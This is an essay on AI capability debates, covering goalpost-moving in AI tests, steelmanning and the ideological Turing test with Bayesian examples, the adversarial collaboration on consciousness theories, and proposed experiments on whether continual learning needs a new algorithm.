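Many people in AI complain that critics name a test, watch a machine pass it and then demand something harder. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a friend of the writer's argues that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, and the result barely made the news. Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. His *Gödel, Escher, Bach* quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's "theorem" that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said he had been talking about intelligence, not AI.

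A field can seem to raise the bar when different people have believed different things all along, so the complaint is fair only if the same person raises it. Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarises Selmer Bringsjord's 1998 article "Chess Is Too Easy", which argues that computers will never be the intellectual equals of their makers. That argument, made after Kasparov's defeat, was a retreat only if Bringsjord had earlier accepted chess as the test.

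Critics often respond that each success shows the old test measured the wrong thing. They are right about chess, since Deep Blue could only play chess. One way to check this response for other tests is to see whether a system that passes can also do the other things people expected the test to predict. Models that do well on ARC can also write software and do advanced mathematics, so they have far more general ability than Deep Blue did. But they haven't produced work that meets Epoch AI's standard. Chollet's suggestion that an ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations therefore looks partly right.

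Critics can find some fault with any test after a machine has passed it, and use that fault as an excuse to dismiss the result. They can avoid this by saying beforehand what would be enough. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI* describes Dwarkesh Patel as pleased that Chollet had set a clear standard with ARC instead of changing his standard as AI improved.

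The foundation openly changes its tests. It describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target", so a perfect score on one version never establishes AGI. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require genuinely new ideas. If most people can't produce such ideas, the new test will be stricter than Chollet's own standard.

### Which claims people remember

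The table of past claims cannot show how often claims about what machines need are wrong, because a single working machine can refute a false claim, while true claims usually stay open. Suppose people make 20 such claims, half of them true, and after 30 years engineers have refuted eight of the false ones and mathematicians have proved one of the true ones. Eight of the nine settled claims, or 89%, would then be wrong, although half of all the claims were true.

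People also forget the claims that turned out to be right, because these end up in textbooks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple perceptrons can do. For example, a perceptron without an intermediate layer cannot tell whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. Today's networks have many intermediate layers, but hardly anyone thinks of the 1969 result as a successful claim about what machines need.

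Optimists have a poor record too. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts can also be too cautious. The one based on biological anchors underestimated how fast effective compute would grow.

The most important current claims about what AGI requires, including those of LeCun, Byrnes and Sutton, are still unsettled. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 experts. Of those who responded, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question had no deadline, and it is already unclear whether the reasoning models of 2026 count as the "current approaches" of early 2025. To find out how often such claims fail, someone would have to record them, with dates and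 definitions, before the outcomes are known, and keep the unsettled ones in the count.

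## Building the best case for rival hypotheses before choosing

The claims of LeCun, Byrnes and Sutton are unsettled, but people who fund or regulate AI have to act on some view of them now. How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on which rival one compares the claim with. Steelmanning means building the strongest version of a view one does not hold, to test one's own view against it. The name reverses "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view that is easy to refute.

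### How a weak rival inflates confidence

Suppose someone gives a favoured hypothesis and its rival a 50% chance each, then makes an observation that had a probability of 0.8 if the favourite is true. If its probability under the rival is *q*, their confidence in the favourite should become

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times q}=\frac{0.8}{0.8+q}$$

The value of *q* might be 0.1 under a weak version of the rival, which raises confidence to 89%, but it might be 0.7 under the best version, which raises confidence only to 53%.

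The difference grows as evidence accumulates. Two independent observations of this kind are enough to pass 95% against the weak version, but passing it against the best version takes 23. Someone who has only considered the weak version can therefore become almost certain from results that barely favour either side.

A rival view often has several versions, and *q* should then be an average across them, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. If the weak and best versions in this example were equally plausible, *q* would be 0.4 and confidence would rise to 67%.

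### Charity, Rapoport's rules and the ideological Turing test

Philosophers had a related idea long before anyone used the word "steelman". In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language. If a translation has the speakers denying something obvious, such as that it is raining during a downpour, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are. Donald Davidson extended this principle of charity to all interpretation. He argued that we can't work out what people mean unless we assume that most of their beliefs are true and fit together.

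In everyday argument, charity means choosing the most reasonable reading of an ambiguous remark. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) distinguishes this from steelmanning, which means deliberately editing an argument even when its meaning was clear. Suppose someone says that LLMs "just predict the next word". A charitable listener takes this as a description of how LLMs learn, not as a denial that they can answer questions. A steelmanner might add an argument the speaker never made, for example that text leaves out much of what people know.

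In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a procedure he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic begins by restating the other person's position so well that the person wishes they had put it that way. The critic then lists points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mentions anything learned from the other person. The critic may object only after these steps. Unlike a steelman, which only has to be strong, the restatement has to satisfy the person who holds the view.

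The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" to measure this skill on Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

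Caplan considers the ability to pass such tests "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". It may also reflect where someone has lived and worked. One reader commented that people in a minority learn the majority's views by being surrounded by people who hold them, which would help a libertarian at a university.

Alan Turing may have followed a similar rule when he designed the original test. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) notes that his critics, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, demanded mastery of human language. On this reading, the test follows Karl Popper's rule that any simplification in a thought experiment should be a concession to one's opponent, or at least acceptable to them.

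### Several hypotheses at once

In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that a researcher with only one theory grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begins to look for facts that fit. He recommended developing every reasonable explanation at the same time, a method he called multiple working hypotheses. One of his examples was the basins of the North American Great Lakes. Rivers might have cut them before the ice age, glaciers might have dug them out, or the Earth's crust might have warped. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed, so a geologist who considered only glaciers would have found plenty of support for that theory and missed the other two causes.

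In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt proposed a stricter procedure called strong inference. Researchers list the alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. Platt thought molecular biology and particle physics had advanced unusually fast because their researchers worked this way.

He offered little evidence for that. E. M. Hafner and Susan Presswood replied in 1965 that research on the weak nuclear force, part of a field Platt had held up as a model, had not followed the procedure. In 2001 William O'Donohue and Jeffrey Buchanan added that nobody can list every alternative. They also argued that an experiment seldom refutes a hypothesis cleanly, because the fault may lie in some other assumption, such as one about the equipment.

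In 1973, Allen Newell, one of the AI pioneers who had expected much from chess, criticised a similar habit in psychology. Psychologists kept testing pairs of opposites, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell doubted the answers would ever add up to an account of the mind, and wanted researchers to build complete models that could perform whole tasks.

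These are good reasons not to expect one decisive experiment about what AGI requires. They count less against Chamberlin's advice, since he expected several explanations to be partly true. Likelihood ratios also let evidence favour one hypothesis without eliminating the others, though they can't help with a hypothesis nobody has thought of.

### What critics of steelmanning object to

Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, calls steelmanning a useful niche skill that doesn't belong in most arguments. Another person's beliefs are a matter of fact, and replacing them with better ones doesn't show what that person believes. Bensinger quotes Holden Karnofsky, who wrote that steelmen of his arguments rarely resemble his actual views. Yudkowsky thinks people should try to pass the ideological Turing test of anyone they respect. He would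 reserve steelmanning for when someone has heard only a garbled popular version of an idea and wants to know what a smart person might mean by it.

Ozy Brennan criticised steelmanning in 2016, using an example about a Marxist and a liberal. According to a comment on a later post, the example shows how someone who restates an argument in the form that seems strongest to them can lose its most important insight. This is a serious problem when the two people start from different assumptions, because the steelmanner tends to replace whatever seems strange.

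*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a 2024 reply to Bensinger, argues that he has it backwards because people usually want to know about the world, not about one another's beliefs. If a criticism of your idea is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, you learn about that weakness only by repairing the criticism. Programmers often do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with their own changes. The reply quotes Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that if you want to produce truth, you "will fix your opponents' arguments for them".

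Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, gives an example in which repairing an argument leads to a new conclusion. A friend who loves dogs advises a sad person to get one. The sad person doesn't like dogs much and finds most of the friend's reasons unconvincing, but is struck by the point that a pet makes the house feel less empty, and decides to get a cat. Addison recommends trying to understand people during a conversation and building steelmen afterwards. If the other person dislikes the steelman, there may be more to learn from them.

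A commenter on the 2024 reply suggested steelmanning for positions and the ideological Turing test for people. That seems right, and whether AGI needs a certain mechanism is a question about positions, so steelmanning would suit it. But the people who hold a position often know the best argument for it, as Riley did when he turned to tacit knowledge in his follow-up post.

Another objection is that steelmanning lends credibility to poor ideas. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an undeserved improvement of someone's argument an "iron man", which can make a careless speaker look thoughtful and waste everyone's time. The 2024 reply concedes the point about time. Its author could not pass an ideological Turing test for extrasensory perception and does not plan to learn how.

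A hypothesis can still be unlikely after someone has built the best version of it. Suppose it starts at 1%, and its best version gives an observation a probability of 0.7, while the alternative gives it 0.8. After the observation, the hypothesis has a probability of about 0.9%. An audience is more likely to overestimate it, because they may remember the improved argument and forget how unlikely the hypothesis was.

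The objection that matters most for theories of intelligence is that someone can patch a hypothesis until it fits everything, and it then predicts nothing. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. After seeing one of them, a defender produces a version of the rival that made this result certain. With a different result, the defender would have produced a different version. All ten versions have to share the rival's original 50%, so this one gets 5%. If the favoured hypothesis started at 50% and gave the result a probability of 0.8, confidence in it becomes

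$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.05\times1}\approx 89\%$$

That is the same as against the weak rival that gave the observation a probability of 0.1. The patched version explains the result perfectly but gains nothing from it. It could have kept more of the 50% if its defenders had committed to it before the experiment, for independent reasons.

### Whether considering the other side reduces bias

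Wanting to be fair is apparently not enough to judge evidence fairly. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty descriptions of two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. Students tended to think the study on their own side was better conducted, and came away with more extreme views. Telling them to be objective and unbiased did little. The researchers told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite, and the bias in that group largely disappeared.

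In their other experiment, students chose questions to find out whether a stranger had a certain personality trait, such as extroversion. They tended to pick questions that would confirm that the stranger had it. Drawing their attention to the opposite trait corrected this better than asking them to be fair.

Later experiments give some idea of when the method works. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining any alternative outcome, not only the exact opposite, reduced people's bias if they found the alternative plausible. This is a reason to build a strong rival. In 2009 Barbara O'Brien had 109 people study a mock police file and name a suspect. Thinking about why they might be wrong made them less biased, but naming additional suspects did not, so listing rival hypotheses may achieve little if nobody argues for them.

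The method can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues (2002) asked people to list ways a historical war might have ended differently. Those asked for ten found the actual outcome more inevitable than those asked for two, apparently because ten were hard to think of.

The participants in these experiments had little at stake in the studies, strangers, suspects and wars they judged. Nobody has shown that a researcher who has defended one theory for 20 years would respond the same way or end up with a truer theory.

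*The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) reports an experiment with 203 people based on Caplan's idea. Participants argued for their own side or the opposite side of issues such as abortion law, either in writing or in an anonymous debate. They earned more if judges preferred their argument and believed that they meant it. Those who argued for the opposite side moved towards it and felt warmer towards their opponents. Part of the shift in opinion remained about two weeks later. The warmth lasted only among the debaters, but the researchers ran the writing sessions at a different time, shortly after the 2024 US election, which may explain the difference.

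Moving towards an opponent's view is an improvement only if the opponent is at least partly right, and the experiment did not measure accuracy. Neither how well people argued nor how convincingly they pretended to hold the opposing view predicted how much they changed their minds. The experiment provides no evidence for Caplan's view that passing the test is a sign of objectivity.

### A test that two rival camps designed together

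Scientists can also ask the supporters of each theory to provide its best version and agree on a joint test, an arrangement the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. A large recent example concerns consciousness rather than intelligence, so its results have no direct bearing on what AGI requires, but it illustrates well what such a test can and can't achieve.

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. The theory's supporters think the network responsible is mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely in a burst called ignition.

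Supporters of both theories agreed with neutral researchers on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* in February 2023, four months before the team announced any results. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

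*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The researchers asked 256 people to watch for particular targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for between half a second and one and a half seconds. They scanned 120 people with MRI, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 102 others, and recorded from electrodes in the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy, because each method has different blind spots.

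| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person sees? | Predicted the back of the cortex, correctly | Predicted the prefrontal cortex. Correct for category, such as face or object, but hardly for the direction a face was pointing |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Predicted lasting activity at the back. Correct for category, but not for direction | Predicted prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears. Only the first occurred |
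| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex, which did not occur | Predicted brief synchrony between prefrontal and visual areas. The agreed measure did not detect it, but an exploratory one did |

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the predicted pair of bursts. Insensitive equipment probably does not explain this, because ten electrodes in visual areas did record such a pair. The lack of synchrony within the back of the cortex is harder to interpret, because few electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas.

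Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* (2023), a commentary on the first results, judged that workspace theory had done worse. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

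Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a rival theory, reviewed the paper for *Nature* before it came out and doubted that it tested the two theories meaningfully. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 scholars, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* described the uproar that followed. The theory's developer, Giulio Tononi, and his colleagues answered that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

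The critics had a point about the test, whether or not "pseudoscience" was a fair word. The predictions were about where and when activity occurs in the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change those details and keep the core of their theory. The core of integrated information theory is especially hard to test because, according to Barrett (2026), nobody has computed phi for any real physical system. The psychologist Joel Snyder also told Zimmer that other theories could have produced the same predictions. If so, a success for one of the two theories would be little evidence that it was better than those left out.

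Lau saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who admired the study, thought the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds. That would still matter a lot, since most scientists belong to neither camp and now have a list of results that both camps agreed in advance would count as failures. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test planned in monkeys and mice, by a team that again includes supporters of both theories.

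### Does continual learning need a new algorithm?

The same approach applies to a current dispute about AGI. LLMs do not yet learn on the job as people do. Some researchers think they will need a new learning algorithm to do so, while others think developers can extend present methods.

The two sides first need to agree on what separates an extended system from a new algorithm, or each will claim every success as its own. One way to draw the line is to call a system extended if it is still a transformer that learns mainly by backpropagation, even if it has files, search tools, further training on its own experience and small changes to the training procedure. A new algorithm would then be one that replaces backpropagation as the main way of learning.

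The best case for a new algorithm starts from how people, over a year at work, form concepts, build further concepts on those and come to see problems differently. If Byrnes is right that notes cannot replace changes to the network, the network has to keep changing, and ordinary training does this badly. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row, and the networks gradually lost the ability to learn. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no useful intermediate layers. Brains keep learning for decades, so they presumably learn in a different way.

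The other side can use the same study. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few little-used units, which is a small change to backpropagation. Developers could combine similar fixes by storing facts in files, training the model nightly to move the most useful knowledge into its weights, and mixing in older material to protect existing skills. The system would also learn from customer feedback and failed programs, not only from its own output. It might be far less efficient than a brain but still affordable.

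Much of the evidence people cite barely helps us choose between these two cases, because both give good reason to expect that today's LLMs will struggle with unfamiliar private software and that LLMs with notes will learn small games. Three other observations would be more informative.

One test is how well an LLM learns a deep new subject. Mathematicians would invent a field, so that it wouldn't be in the training data, and write a textbook in which each of 20 chapters depends on the one before. A group of students would study the book, as would an LLM with fixed weights that can take unlimited notes. The important result is whether the LLM matches the students on new problems from the last few chapters.

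Researchers could also study an extended system as it works at one company for a year, without anyone choosing its training data. Each month they would compare it with a fresh copy of the original LLM given the same files. If the extended system's lead were still growing after 12 months, and it had lost none of its older skills, it would have learned something that the files alone do not provide.

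Finally, someone could build a learner with a new algorithm, give it the same computing power and experience as the best extended system, and see whether it develops a lead over that system that grows with time on the job.

The probabilities below are illustrative, not measured. A ratio marked "for new" favours the view that a new algorithm is needed, and one marked "for extension" favours the view that extending present methods is enough.

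| Observation | Probability if a new algorithm is needed | Probability if present methods can be extended | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM with notes matches students on the last chapters | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 for extension | 2.25 for new |
| Extended system's lead still grows after a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 for extension | 1.8 for new |
| New algorithm pulls ahead in the matched test | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 for new | 1.8 for extension |

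The probabilities of 0.1 allow for tests that turn out to be easier, or less fair, than their designers intended. The ratios in the last column are small because failures are weak evidence. For example, even if a new algorithm is needed, the matched test might use the wrong one.

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a new algorithm is needed, then the LLM fails the textbook test and the extended system stops improving. The combined likelihood ratio is 2.25 × 1.8, or about 4, which raises that confidence to 80%. This is probably too high, because one cause could explain both failures.

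Suppose the same person had considered only a cruder opponent, who says that today's LLMs need only longer notes and gives them a 90% chance of passing each test. Each failure would then have a ratio of 9, and the two together would raise the person's confidence to almost 99%. The person would have refuted the crude opponent but learned much less about whether developers can extend present methods.

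There might also be several causes at work, as in Chamberlin's account of the Great Lakes. Backpropagation might remain the main way of learning while a new mechanism decides what to store and when. Under the agreed border, that would count as a success for extension, although the people who had asked for something new would have been right that a new mechanism was needed.
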